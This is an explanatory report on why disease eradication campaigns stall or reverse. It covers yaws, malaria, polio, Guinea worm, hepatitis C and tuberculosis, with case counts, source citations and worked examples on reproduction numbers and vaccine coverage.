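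The trend in yaws cases is hard to read. Papua New Guinea reported 100,165 suspected cases in 2023, about 45 percent of the world total, which implies roughly 220,000 worldwide. The lower figure for 2024 does not show a fall, because Indonesia and two other countries that reported in 2023 had not yet sent in their numbers. Suspected cases also include many other sores. In the New Ireland trial, laboratories confirmed yaws in only 297 of 1,026 ulcers. But in most of the 82 countries, nobody is counting cases. Reported cases are far below the 2.5 million estimated in 1964, so the resurgence did not undo all of the first campaign's gains, although an estimate and a count of reported cases are not really comparable.

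The WHO missed its 2020 target for eradicating yaws and moved the date to 2030. In November 2026 its *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* described eradication as off track and put resources for all neglected tropical diseases at 30 percent below their level before Covid-19. According to *Strengthening funding and integration for NTD elimination*, in Africa only Cameroon, the Central African Republic and Congo have carried out mass treatment of whole communities since 2020, and programmes there are short of money and tests.

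Proving success will also take years. *Guidance for conducting and evaluating serological surveys* recommends three rounds of blood tests in young children over three to ten years after a region's last case, with infection below 1 percent each time. A region with its last case in 2028 could not finish these tests before 2031.

Some scientists doubt that yaws can be eradicated, and Science reports that their argument with the WHO became heated. Sascha Knauf of the German Primate Center has found the yaws bacterium in African monkeys and apes, and an infected animal might pass it to a hunter. India stopped yaws from spreading between people, but the same may not be possible in Central and West Africa, where people hunt these animals.

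### Malaria, 1955 to 1969

The World Health Assembly launched the Global Malaria Eradication Programme in 1955, three years after the yaws campaign began. Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from person to person. Workers sprayed the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses, where the mosquitoes rest after biting. If spraying kept transmission down for several years, the parasites already in people would die out and the spraying could stop. Health workers also treated patients with chloroquine, a cheap and very effective drug. Planners left out most of tropical Africa, where transmission was heaviest and health services were scarcest.

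The programme achieved a great deal elsewhere. By 1978 about a quarter of the countries that had malaria in 1950 were free of it, most of them in Europe and the Americas. Malaria cases in India fell from an estimated 75 million a year in the late 1940s to around 100,000 in the early 1960s. In Sri Lanka they fell from nearly 3 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963.

Malaria then increased again in both countries. Sri Lanka stopped spraying and searched less carefully for cases, and in 1969 it had about half a million. India had more than 6 million in 1976. American funding, which had paid for much of the programme, began to run out after 1963, and in 1969 the Assembly dropped the goal of eradicating malaria from every country in the near term.

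Resistance was part of the reason the malaria campaign fell short. Scientists had seen mosquitoes survive DDT in Greece in the early 1950s, and planners argued for a short, intense campaign partly because they had to finish before resistance spread. They did not finish, and by around 1960 malaria parasites in South-East Asia and South America were surviving chloroquine. In the following decades resistant strains reached Africa, where the drug had been the main defence for children. Patients now take artemisinin combinations instead.

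It is debatable how much of the resurgence was due to resistance. In Sri Lanka the epidemic was under way before scientists confirmed DDT resistance in the main mosquito, which points to the lapse in spraying and searching as the first cause. Yaws supports that reading, since it came back even though *Advances in the Treatment of Yaws* reports no penicillin resistance in the disease after more than 50 years of use. The second yaws campaign is in a worse position, because resistance to its pill appeared within a few years of the first mass treatments. Teams now have to check whether each patient's sores have healed and give penicillin if they have not, which makes each further year of the campaign more expensive.

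### Slow progress and lost progress

A forecaster can use a flatter curve to describe slow progress, such as the long plateau in measles vaccination. But progress against yaws and malaria reversed, and a curve of steadily rising coverage cannot show that.

The reason lies in the reproduction number. Suppose each case leads to 0.8 others during a campaign and 1.2 after it ends. Starting from 1,000 cases, ten rounds of infection under the campaign leave about 107. Ten more rounds without it bring the number back to about 660. If each round takes a year, ten years without the campaign undo about eight years of its work, and past spending does nothing to slow the return. If the campaign had continued until no cases were left, ending it would have been safe except for infections brought in from abroad.

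A cure for a non-infectious illness does not carry this risk in the same form. If a programme that cures a cancer closes, the untreated backlog grows only as fast as new people fall ill, and any resistance to the treatment does not spread from patient to patient. For an infectious disease, a forecast needs both an expected date and the chance that the programme stops before reaching zero cases. Extending Sri Lanka's malaria figures for 1946 to 1963 would have put the last case within a year or two, but the island's last locally caught case was in 2012.

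## Campaigns still unfinished: polio and Guinea worm

The campaigns against yaws and malaria ended before eradicating their diseases, but the polio campaign has continued for 38 years and the Guinea worm campaign for about 40. These two have each cut cases by more than 99.9 percent and still have staff, donors and a working method, so they show what can delay eliminating the last cases even when a campaign continues. Neither delivers a cure, because polio has vaccines but no treatment that reverses the paralysis, and Guinea worm has neither a vaccine nor a drug.

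### Polio since 1988

Polio is a viral infection of the gut that spreads mainly through faeces on hands and in water. In about one in 200 infected people, the virus reaches the nervous system and causes permanent paralysis, usually in a leg. Most victims are under five. Jonas Salk's injected vaccine, made from killed virus, came into use in 1955, and Albert Sabin's oral vaccine, made from weakened live virus, followed in the early 1960s. The oral vaccine is cheap, and a volunteer can give it as two drops on the tongue, so it became the campaign's main tool.

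The World Health Assembly launched the campaign to eradicate polio in 1988 with a target date of 2000. The campaign missed that date and later ones. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of the WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and others, runs it. The usual starting figure is 350,000 paralysed children in 125 countries in 1988. This is an estimate, about ten times the number that governments reported that year. In 2000 they reported 719, a fall of 99.8 percent from the estimate in 12 years. The campaign has spent the 26 years since trying to eliminate the remaining cases.

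Wild poliovirus comes in three types. Nobody has found type 2 since 1999 or type 3 since 2012, and type 1 now circulates continuously only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Both countries once had far more polio, with about 20,000 cases a year in Pakistan and 2,000 in Afghanistan in the early 1990s, according to *Afghanistan reports 4 more wild poliovirus* (outbreaknewstoday, 2026).

| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Elsewhere | World | Virus found in sewage, healthy people and other sources |
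|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 12 | 0 | 33 | 224 |
| 2019 | 29 | 147 | 0 | 176 | 468 |
| 2020 | 56 | 84 | 0 | 140 | 504 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 66 |
| 2022 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 30 | 63 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 189 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 0 | 99 | 772 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 0 | 52 | 760 |
| 2026, so far | 42 (23 October) | 11 (30 November) | 0 | at least 53 | 180 (11 August) |

The world totals to 2025 come from the WHO's weekly slides, which the Czech public health institute (SZU) reposted as *Polio Global update 12Aug2026* (2026). Most of the Afghan figures come from an earlier edition, SZU's *Polio Global update 26Nov2025* (2025), and the newest Afghan count is from Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan had recorded nine cases in 2026 by 25 November, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026), and eleven by the end of the month, according to Khan's *11th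 polio case of 2026 reported from K-P's Khyber district* (2026).

In 2021 and again in 2023, the count of paralysed children suggested that eradication was close. The last column, which counts detections of the virus by other means, was less encouraging. Between 2022 and 2023, cases fell from 30 to 12 but detections tripled, and the following year cases rose eightfold. Between 2024 and 2025, cases fell by almost half while detections barely changed. Detections are an imperfect measure, because laboratories find more virus when they test more samples, but they were the better warning both times.

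The figures for late 2025 were also misleading because testing was delayed. Afghanistan sends its samples to a laboratory in Islamabad, and from 12 October 2025 a border closure kept them from getting there. When GPEI's advisers met that November, they had nine Afghan cases for the year, compared with 25 in 2024. The final figure was 21. Some of the extra twelve may have been children who fell ill in the last weeks of the year, but a good part of the apparent improvement was due to samples that hadn't yet been tested.

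In mid-August 2026 the world total was 18 polio cases, slightly below the 21 of a year earlier. Afghanistan's count then rose from 32 on 23 September to 42 on 23 October. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 48 on 24 October. Health Policy Watch's *Wild poliovirus transmission persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* gives 38 at almost the same date in 2025. The 2026 count is therefore ahead of 2025's, even with five weeks of Afghan data missing.

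### Infections that nobody sees

Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, or only something like a mild cold, but they still pass on the virus. If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, the chance that 100 infections cause no paralysis is 0.995 to the power of 100, or 61 percent. For 200 infections it is 37 percent. At that rate, the 52 cases of 2025 imply roughly 10,000 infections, and probably more, because vaccinated children can carry the virus with little risk of paralysis.

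Surveillance and containment, the method that ended smallpox in India, fails against polio. By the time a polio team finds a paralysed child, about 200 people have probably been infected, and many of them live elsewhere. GPEI therefore repeatedly vaccinates every young child across whole regions. A vaccination round in Afghanistan in September 2026 aimed to reach more than 12.7 million children in four days.

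To find the virus, health workers look for any child with sudden floppy weakness in a limb and send a stool sample to a laboratory. Other conditions cause the same weakness in at least one of every 100,000 children under 15 each year. If a district reports no such cases, its staff are probably not looking, so managers judge how well they are searching by the number of paralysed children who turn out not to have polio. Laboratories also test sewage from 127 sites in Pakistan and 45 in Afghanistan.

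Karachi shows why the sewage tests are needed. According to GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification*, the city had no polio cases in 2025, but its sewage kept testing positive for the virus. Most of the strains were closely related, which means the virus was spreading within the city and not just arriving with travellers. The Commission, the independent panel that will decide whether polio has been eradicated, rated surveillance in both countries as high in quality. Unlike the yaws campaign, the polio programme mostly knows where its disease is, but still cannot stop it from spreading.

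### Closed areas, refusals and an open border

In 2024 the Taliban authorities halted house-to-house polio vaccination in Afghanistan. Since that October, teams have worked "site to site", setting up at a fixed place, such as a mosque, where parents bring their children. This misses many of the youngest children, who are most at risk. Campaign quality was reasonably good in the eastern region, where transmission fell sharply in 2025, but low in the south, where transmission remained intense. The Commission thought it very challenging to reach the quality needed for eradication without going door to door.

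In Pakistan the worst area is the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border, where armed groups keep vaccinators out of many places. Health workers have died doing this job. The Commission concluded that the tactics there had not worked. But insecurity does not explain every gap. The Commission blamed weak management elsewhere, especially the uneven campaigns in Karachi, a port city that vaccinators can enter.

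Some families refuse the vaccine even where teams can reach them. In 2003 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination for almost a year over rumours that it made girls infertile, and the virus spread from Nigeria to countries that had been free of it. In 2011 the CIA used a doctor's hepatitis B vaccination drive as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. The next year militant commanders in Waziristan, near the Afghan border, banned polio teams, accused vaccinators of spying and demanded an end to American drone strikes. A family without a working clinic or clean water may also grow suspicious when polio teams come to the door many times a year, offering drops for a disease the family has never seen and nothing for the illnesses it has.

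Refusal and lack of access are hard to tell apart in the records, because a child goes unvaccinated whether a commander bans vaccination, a father says the children are out, or a vaccinator is too frightened to walk down the lane.

Large numbers of people cross the border, carrying the virus along three main routes. The southern and central routes still had active transmission at the end of 2025. Genetic analysis shows how quickly progress can be reversed. The virus's family tree shrank from 2020 to 2023, but in 2024 it grew so much that scientists split two clusters into eight, three of which were still active in 2025.

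Afghan officials attribute the 2026 rise in cases to refugees returning from Pakistan. This fits the east fairly well, where Xinhua's *6 new polio cases confirmed in E. Afghanistan amid returnee influx* (2026) places most of the six cases in Nangarhar, the province beside the main crossing, and quotes a health official there blaming the returns. The explanation fits the south less well. Xinhua's *Afghanistan records 7 new polio cases, raising 2026 total to 32* (2026) reports that six of the seven cases announced in September were in the southern provinces of Kandahar and Helmand. The Commission had described intense transmission and poor campaigns in the south ten months earlier, and by September Pakistan was recording far fewer cases than Afghanistan. Returning families may have brought the virus in, but it paralysed Afghan children because so many lacked protection.

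Other countries stay exposed while this lasts. Wild virus from the region turned up in Germany in October 2025. Polio has been an official international health emergency since 5 May 2014, and the WHO extended its emergency recommendations again in May 2026, according to GPEI's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The Commission judged it "highly unlikely" that transmission would stop by the end of 2026, and even if it did, certification could not follow before 2029.

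### Outbreaks that start from the vaccine

The oral vaccine contains a live virus, which is both its main strength and its main fault. The weakened virus multiplies in the child's gut and produces immunity there, which stops the child from passing on wild polio later. The child also excretes the vaccine virus for some weeks and can infect playmates. The virus soon dies out if most children are immune, but where coverage is low it can spread for a year or more, mutating until it can paralyse people again. Health agencies call the result circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus.

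Laboratories classify a type 1 poliovirus as vaccine-derived when it differs from the vaccine strain at ten or more positions in one gene, and a type 2 virus when it differs at six or more. In 2025 doctors in Honduras found a paralysed eight-year-old with a type 1 virus that had nine changes, one short of the threshold, and the health authorities ran vaccination campaigns there and in Nicaragua.

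Type 2 has caused most of these outbreaks. Wild type 2 had disappeared, so in April 2016 countries stopped using the type 2 part of the oral vaccine, all within about two weeks. Planners expected the vaccine virus to die out, but it survived in places with poor coverage, and children born after the switch had no gut immunity to it. Health workers responded to the new outbreaks with more type 2 vaccine, which started further outbreaks where too few children received it. In 2020 vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed more than 1,000 people.

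Vaccine-derived poliovirus paralysed 448 people in 2024, more than four times as many as wild virus did. It had caused 161 cases in 2025 by mid-November, more than 60 percent of them in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Yemen. In northern Yemen, which had 30 cases, teams could not run a vaccination campaign. In 2025 a lineage from Nigeria turned up in samples from Britain, Germany, Poland and Israel, but it paralysed no one in Europe. In South Sudan, 20 people had fallen ill with vaccine-derived type 1 and seven with type 2 by late November 2026.

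Despite these numbers, the oral vaccine has done far more good than harm. It cut polio from an estimated 350,000 cases a year to a few hundred. The injected vaccine cannot start an outbreak, and 43 countries in the WHO's European region now use only this vaccine. But it gives weaker immunity in the gut, so a child who has had it can still carry the virus. It also has to be injected by a trained person.

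Scientists have since developed a better type 2 oral vaccine, nOPV2, and countries began using it in 2021. Changes to its genes make it much less likely to regain the ability to paralyse. Supplies are now stable, but GPEI says the vaccine is still limited by a lack of money and by campaigns that reach too few children, the same problems it reports with the old vaccine. nOPV2 lowers the chance that a poor campaign will start a new outbreak, but it doesn't help the campaign reach more children.

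Polio also needs a step that smallpox did not. Once the wild virus is gone worldwide, countries must stop using the ordinary oral vaccine, or the vaccine will keep causing outbreaks. The experience of 2016 suggests that they can do this safely only if vaccination coverage is already high in the places where it is now lowest.

### How India stopped transmission

Before 2011 many specialists expected India to be the last country with polio. Hundreds of thousands of babies were born each month in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, many into crowded places with poor sanitation, and India recorded 741 wild cases in 2009, more than any other country. It had 42 in 2010 and one in 2011, in a small girl in West Bengal who fell ill that January. The WHO's South-East Asia region has found no wild virus since.

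Part of the trouble was that diarrhoea and other gut infections interfered with the vaccine, so some children were paralysed after seven doses or more. Nicholas Grassly and colleagues estimated in 2007 that, in the worst parts of Uttar Pradesh, one dose of the standard vaccine against all three types protected only 11 percent of children from type 1. One dose of a newer vaccine against type 1 alone protected 30 percent. If each dose acts independently, ten doses of the old vaccine protect 69 percent of children and ten doses of the new one protect 97 percent. India began using the type 1 vaccine in 2005, and in 2010 it added one that covered types 1 and 3 together.

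The rest of the work was delivering the drops. Vaccinators went from house to house almost every month in the worst areas. They chalked a mark on each door to show whether they had reached all the children inside, and a second team went back to the houses where the first had missed a child. Other teams worked at railway stations, on moving trains, and at brick kilns and building sites where migrant families lived. Staff kept lists of newborns. Many Muslim families in western Uttar Pradesh distrusted the drops, so the programme hired women from the same neighbourhoods to visit them, and asked imams and Muslim universities for support. From 2009 managers put extra effort into 107 sub-districts where the virus kept surviving, 66 in Uttar Pradesh and 41 in Bihar.

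The two-type vaccine and the push in the 107 sub-districts came at nearly the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the result to credit to the vaccine. The type 1 vaccine alone had not eliminated polio in five years. The most useful comparison is with Pakistan, which had access to the same vaccines and has a similar climate and similarly crowded cities. India's government could send a vaccinator to every house in the country, but Pakistan's cannot, and Afghanistan's has chosen not to since 2024.

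Vaccination campaigns can succeed despite insecurity, though. Nigeria's last wild polio cases were in 2016 in Borno, a state partly controlled by the armed group Boko Haram, and the WHO certified its African region free of wild polio in 2020. Imported virus later paralysed one child in Malawi and eight people in Mozambique before vaccinators stopped its spread.

### Guinea worm: filters, bandages and rumours

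Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch by drinking pond water containing copepods, tiny crustaceans that carry the worm's larvae. The infected person notices nothing for about a year. Then a female worm up to a metre long comes out over days or weeks through a burning blister, usually on the leg or foot. People often put the leg in water to ease the pain, and the worm releases larvae into the water, where copepods eat them. The disease seldom kills, but it can stop people from walking or working for months.

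A person with Guinea worm is therefore a danger to others only while a worm is emerging, and only through water. A programme can break the cycle at several points without any medicine:

- Families strain drinking water through fine cloth, or get it from a well.
- Workers treat ponds with temephos, a chemical that kills copepods.
- Volunteers bandage the wound and keep the patient out of the water until the whole worm is out.
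- Governments pay cash rewards to anyone who reports a case.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started the campaign to eradicate Guinea worm in 1980. The Carter Center, the charity founded by former president Jimmy Carter, has led it since 1986, when there were an estimated 3.5 million cases a year in about 20 countries in Africa and Asia. In 2025 there were ten cases, four each in Chad and Ethiopia and two in South Sudan, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). *Guinea Worm Eradication* (Davis, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the decline came from decades of ordinary measures by villagers and health workers, not from any single invention.

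Finding each remaining Guinea worm infection now takes an enormous amount of searching. In 2025 the national programmes investigated more than a million reports of possible infections, nearly all within 24 hours, and confirmed 10 human and 683 animal infections, or one for about every 1,400 reports. A programme cannot cut back on this work as cases disappear, because a year without reports may only mean that nobody looked. Chad had reported no cases for about ten years when health workers found the disease there again in 2010. No test is in wide use for detecting an infection before the worm emerges, so programmes learn of each exposure about twelve months late, when the family may have moved or the pond dried up.

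### Worms in dogs

In 2012 programmes began finding large numbers of infected dogs in Chad. The worms are the same species that infects people, and a dog with an emerging worm contaminates a pond just as a person does. Dogs drink from ponds and eat raw fish and fish guts, which can also carry the larvae, and health education cannot keep an infected dog out of the water.

Human cases of Guinea worm fell from 3.5 million in 1986 to 22 in 2015. Over the next ten years they rose as high as 54 and then fell only to ten. Infections in animals explain much of the delay. Health agencies had judged the campaign by human cases from the start, but those cases had become a small part of the parasite's population.

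| Country | Human cases, 2025 | Infected animals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 0 | 445 |
| Chad | 4 | 147 |
| Angola | 0 | 70 |
| Mali | 0 | 17 |
| South Sudan | 2 | 3 |
| Ethiopia | 4 | 1 |

The WHO certified Cameroon as free of Guinea worm in 2007. The country now has about two thirds of the world's known infected animals and no human patients.

Chad pays people to report infected dogs, has owners tie up those dogs until the worm is out, and teaches fishing families to bury or burn fish guts. In high-risk villages, owners also tether healthy dogs during the months when most worms appear. Infections in Chad's domestic animals fell by 47 percent in 2025, the sixth yearly fall in a row. A 2026 study cited by Davis and colleagues linked a combination of drug treatment and behaviour change to fewer emerging worms in Chadian dogs, though an association is weaker evidence than a randomised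 trial.

Despite progress in Chad, increases in Cameroon and Angola pushed the world total of animal infections slightly above the previous year's. Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reported in November that animal infections were rising again in Moyen-Chari, a province in southern Chad, after several years of decline. Eradication is also difficult in Mali, where insecurity prevents health workers from reaching some areas safely and traders move dogs from place to place.

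### How much a better tool would have helped

Guinea worm has come closer to zero in people than polio has, even though the polio vaccines are far better tools than a cloth filter. Most polio infections go unnoticed, so vaccinators have to reach almost every child. A Guinea worm is easy to see once it emerges, so a village volunteer with a bandage can stop the patient from infecting others. This difference explains more of the gap than the quality of the tools does.

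Silent infection doesn't explain why polio survives in two countries and not in the others, since infections are just as silent in India. In those two countries, the obstacle is that vaccinators can't reach some children. Suppose a district has 1,000 young children, 200 of whom live where no vaccinator can ever go. Each dose of the present vaccine protects 30 percent of the children who receive it, as in Uttar Pradesh, while a perfect new vaccine protects all of them at once. Even the perfect vaccine would leave the 200 children unprotected.

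| | Protected after 1 round | Protected after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Present vaccine, 800 children reached | 240 | 777 |
| Perfect vaccine, 800 children reached | 800 | 800 |
| Present vaccine, all 1,000 children reached | 300 | 972 |

If each case infects six others where nobody is immune, a typical textbook figure for polio, transmission stops when about 833 of the 1,000 children are immune. Neither ten rounds of the present vaccine nor the perfect vaccine gets the district to that level, so the outbreak ends only when vaccinators reach the other 200 children.

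The perfect vaccine does reach its ceiling nine rounds sooner, which could matter a lot in practice. Local truces and shifts in the front line sometimes open an area for a few days, and a team with a one-dose vaccine would need only one visit instead of the many that the present vaccine requires. A better vaccine could also have shortened India's campaign by several years, and one that never reverts would have prevented most of the paralysis that polio causes today. The WHO's African office has begun to use AI to find gaps in surveillance and weak spots in vaccination campaigns, and this too will help most in places that the teams can enter.

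The case for a new tool is stronger for Guinea worm. Volunteers already work in most of the villages concerned, and owners will often tie up a dog when asked, but they have no way of knowing which dogs are infected. Modelling suggests that screening dogs could help in Chad, and a cheap test that found the infection months before the worm emerged would let owners tether only the infected animals. A drug that killed the worm inside the dog would help even more. Neither would need a new health service to deliver it, though in Mali a health worker would still have to reach the village.

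## Drugs and vaccines with no eradication campaign: hepatitis C, tuberculosis and Covid-19

The polio and Guinea worm campaigns send workers out to find the people who need help. For most new medicines, a company sells the drug, a government or a patient pays, and people go to a clinic if they know they are ill. A new cure will probably spread this way, so the record of ordinary health care may predict its speed better than the eradication campaigns do. Hepatitis C is the closest example, because since 2013 doctors have had a short, safe treatment that cures almost everyone who takes it.

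### Where hepatitis C patients drop out

Hepatitis C is a virus that infects the liver and spreads through blood, mostly through reused medical needles, unscreened transfusions and syringes that drug users share. Over decades it can cause severe scarring of the liver (cirrhosis) and liver cancer. The older treatment was a long course of interferon injections that cured 40 to 65 percent of patients and often caused depression and anaemia. In December 2013 American regulators approved sofosbuvir, a tablet that stops the virus from copying itself. Taken with a second drug for 12 weeks, it cures more than 95 percent of patients.

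The WHO's *Global hepatitis report 2026* estimates that 68 million people had hepatitis C at some time between 2015 and 2024. The true number could be as low as 46 million or as high as 102 million, because most of these people have never been tested. Doctors diagnosed 24 million of them and treated 13 million. In 2024, about 47 million people still had the virus, and about 240,000 died of it.

| Of every 100 people with hepatitis C, 2015–2024 | World | WHO African region | WHO Eastern Mediterranean region |
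|---|---|---|---|
| Never diagnosed | 64 | 88 | 56 |
| Diagnosed but not treated | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Treated | 20 | 2 | 31 |
| Cured, if the drugs work in 95 percent | 19 | 2 | 29 |

People usually feel well for years after catching hepatitis C, so they have no reason to ask for a test, and most never get one. Testing starts with a finger prick to check for antibodies, which stay in the blood even after the virus has gone. Anyone who tests positive therefore needs a second test for the virus itself, which usually requires a laboratory. In Egypt's national screening campaign, 2.2 million people had antibodies but only 1.6 million had a confirmed infection, according to *Egypt's Ambitious Strategy to Eliminate Hepatitis C Virus*.

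A health worker then checks the liver and prescribes the tablets, and somebody has to pay for them. Many patients never get this far. In *Number of people treated for hepatitis C virus infection in 2014-2023*, the Polaris Observatory Collaborators (2025), an international group that tracks the disease, divide diagnosed patients into rough thirds. One third come for treatment within one to three years, another third come if somebody contacts them and explains the disease, and the rest need more help. In a study in Uzbekistan, 42 percent of the patients who had dropped out did not know that the infection could lead to liver cancer.

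Few patients drop out after starting the tablets. Egypt's clinics cured 98.5 percent of patients with the main drug combination, so the tablets work almost as well in ordinary care as in trials, unlike malaria treatment. Of the 81 people in 100 who are not cured, the present tablets fail only one, so a better drug would add little by itself. Researchers led by the University of Liverpool are working on a single-injection cure and expect to apply for approval in 2028. It could help people who find it hard to take tablets for 12 weeks, and it might let a nurse test and treat a patient in one visit.

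Treatment is also barely keeping up with new infections. The Polaris group counts about 802,000 people treated in 2023, and the WHO estimates 900,000 new infections in 2024. People who inject drugs account for around 44 percent of new infections, and health services give each of them an average of 35 clean needles a year, against a 2030 target of 300. The number of people living with hepatitis C fell by 20 percent between 2015 and 2024, but much of that drop happened in a few years and a few countries.

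### What cheaper tablets changed

Gilead, the American maker of sofosbuvir, charged $1,000 a pill in the United States, or $84,000 for a full course. In September 2014, nine months after the drug was approved, the company licensed several Indian manufacturers to sell generic versions in 91 developing countries (Murphy 2014). Countries outside the licence had to negotiate or find a way around the patent. Malaysia issued a compulsory licence, a government order that lets other firms make a patented drug. The medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF) paid $1,400 to $1,800 per patient in 2015 and later $120. A generic course now costs $55 to $100.

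The price therefore fell by more than 99 percent within a few years, and the effect depended on the country's income. In rich countries, the number of patients treated peaked in 2016, when prices were near their highest, and then fell by more than 40 percent as the drugs got cheaper. Treatment there depended on whether the public insurer agreed to pay. In the European Union, treatment jumped in 2017, when nearly all member states dropped rules reserving the tablets for people with advanced liver damage.

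Cheaper tablets brought in more patients in poorer countries. Patients in Pakistan bought more than 70 percent of their treatment privately, which few could have done at the original price. But the number of people treated in Pakistan and India peaked in 2018, once those who were already diagnosed and could afford the drugs had bought them. The Polaris group found the same stall or decline in every country and region, rich or poor, that did not look for new patients. It warns governments against taking the decline as a sign that the disease is disappearing.

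The number of people treated worldwide rose from 130,000 in 2014 to 1.8 million in 2015, peaked at 2.7 million in 2019 and then fell to about 800,000 a year. The group also estimates that more than 15 percent of the tablets bought in low- and middle-income countries expired before anyone took them. Clinics lacked laboratory supplies or diagnosed too few patients, and some tablets never left the warehouse.

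Even a free drug can reach few patients at first, as happened in Ghana. Egypt promised Ghana enough hepatitis C tablets to treat at least 50,000 patients, and Ghana started its programme in 2023. By mid-2025 it had trained more than 700 health workers and opened 19 treatment centres, but fewer than 1,000 patients had started treatment. Over 90 percent of those who finished treatment were cured.

### How Egypt found and treated its patients

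Egypt once had the highest rate of hepatitis C in the world. From the 1950s to the early 1980s, government health teams gave millions of people injections to treat schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, often with badly sterilised glass syringes. By 2015 more than 5 million people had the virus, which caused 7.6 percent of the country's deaths.

*Hepatitis C Elimination in Egypt* (Gomaa, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) reports that Egypt had been treating patients with interferon since 2007, so by 2014 it had 26 specialised centres, a national committee and a long list of people who had refused the old drugs or not been cured by them. It also reports that the committee negotiated a price of $900 a course for sofosbuvir with Gilead, about 1 percent of the American price. According to *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment*, Egypt had also rejected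 the drug's patent applications, which left local companies free to make it.

1. In late 2014 the government opened a website where patients could register for treatment. On the first day 103,000 people signed up, and within a month more than 500,000 had. There was only enough medicine for 50,000 patients in the first three months, so doctors started with those whose livers were most damaged.
2. Local generics arrived in early 2016 and brought the price below $300 a course, and by 2018 below $100. The number of centres grew to more than 150, and by mid-2016 a new patient could start treatment within a week of registering.
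3. By 2018 more than 2 million people had started treatment, and the programme was running out of patients. Fewer than 10,000 a month were registering, although the country needed to treat at least 350,000 a year to meet its goal. Two to three million Egyptians were still infected without knowing it.
4. From October 2018 the government offered every adult a finger-prick test costing $0.56. Teams worked in squares, markets, mosques, churches and workplaces, and recorded each result in a central database. Anyone who tested positive got an appointment at the nearest centre on the spot. In seven months nearly 50 million of the 62.5 million adults had a test, and doctors treated 1.6 million people.

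In 2022 Egypt's health ministry tested a representative sample of 20,881 people and found 92 with the virus, or 0.4 percent. That rate was 93 percent lower than in 2015. The country took about eight years to go from a new drug to near-universal treatment. It waited a long time for cheap tablets at the start and did its mass testing in a few months near the end.

Sources disagree on how many Egyptians received treatment. The WHO gives 5.5 million by the end of 2020, Gomaa and colleagues give more than 4 million, and the Polaris group's estimate of Egypt's share of the world total works out at about 3.4 million. Private sales, which are hard to count, may explain some of the difference. Even on the lowest figure, Egypt accounts for 27 percent of people treated worldwide in ten years. The rest of the world treated only about one infected person in six.

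Other countries can copy the method, but few would find patients as cheaply. Egypt's campaign tested about 31 adults for each infected person it found. In a country where 0.6 percent of people have the virus, the world average, testers would have to test about 167. At Egypt's price for a test, that is $93 per patient found instead of $17, not counting the laboratory test and the staff. Countries with low infection rates do better to start with prisons, drug clinics and older age groups, as England and Italy have. Egypt also had a president who publicly backed the campaign, and its own drug factories.

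In 2015 Georgia, which had a small population and a high infection rate, began the first national programme to eliminate hepatitis C, using tablets that Gilead supplied free. By the end of 2025 it had tested 89 percent of adults and reduced infections by 67 percent. Pakistan now has about 9 million infected people, more than any other country. In July 2024 its government adopted a plan to treat half of them by 2027, using locally made tablets and door-to-door testing.

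### Tuberculosis after seventy years of treatment

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air when a sick person coughs. Doctors have been able to cure it with combinations of drugs since the 1950s, but it still kills more people than any other single infectious agent.

An estimated 10.6 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2025 and 1.13 million died, according to *WHO report* (Smith, 2026), a summary of the WHO's latest figures. Health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million of those who fell ill, or 79 percent. Treatment succeeds in about 90 percent of patients whose tuberculosis is not drug-resistant. If every reported patient had started treatment and none had drug-resistant tuberculosis, about 71 of every 100 people who fell ill would have been cured. Some of the other 2.2 million were treated by private doctors who never reported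 them, so the number who went without care is smaller.

The standard course of tuberculosis drugs lasts six months because some of the bacteria grow very slowly, and antibiotics kill mainly those that are growing. Patients usually feel better after a few weeks, but to finish the course they may have to travel, miss work or put up with side effects. Those who stop early can relapse, and the surviving bacteria may be resistant to the drugs. Even where the drugs are free, 47 percent of affected households in 41 national surveys spent or lost more than a fifth of their yearly income because of the illness. Social protection, which can help with those costs, reaches 94 percent of people in Mongolia but 3.1 percent in Uganda (WHO, 2025).

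A missed diagnosis does more harm with tuberculosis than with most illnesses, because an untreated patient keeps infecting other people. Many clinics still look for the bacteria under a microscope, a method that misses a large share of cases. In 2025 only 59 percent of newly diagnosed patients received a recommended rapid test as their initial test. Wealth alone does not solve the problem. The WHO's European region, which includes Central Asia as well as the European Union, also misses one case in five, according to UNRIC (2026).

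Drug-resistant tuberculosis is treated less often and less successfully than other tuberculosis. About 370,000 people developed a form resistant to rifampicin, the most important drug, in 2025. Only 42 percent started treatment, which succeeds in about 70 percent of patients, so roughly 29 percent of those who developed it were cured.

Resistant tuberculosis also provides the best evidence that a health service can take up a new treatment quickly. Older courses could last as long as 20 months. The share of treated patients on a new six-month course rose from only 18 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2025. Health services made much slower progress in finding people outside their care, as the share of all tuberculosis cases they found and reported rose from 78 to 79 percent over the same year.

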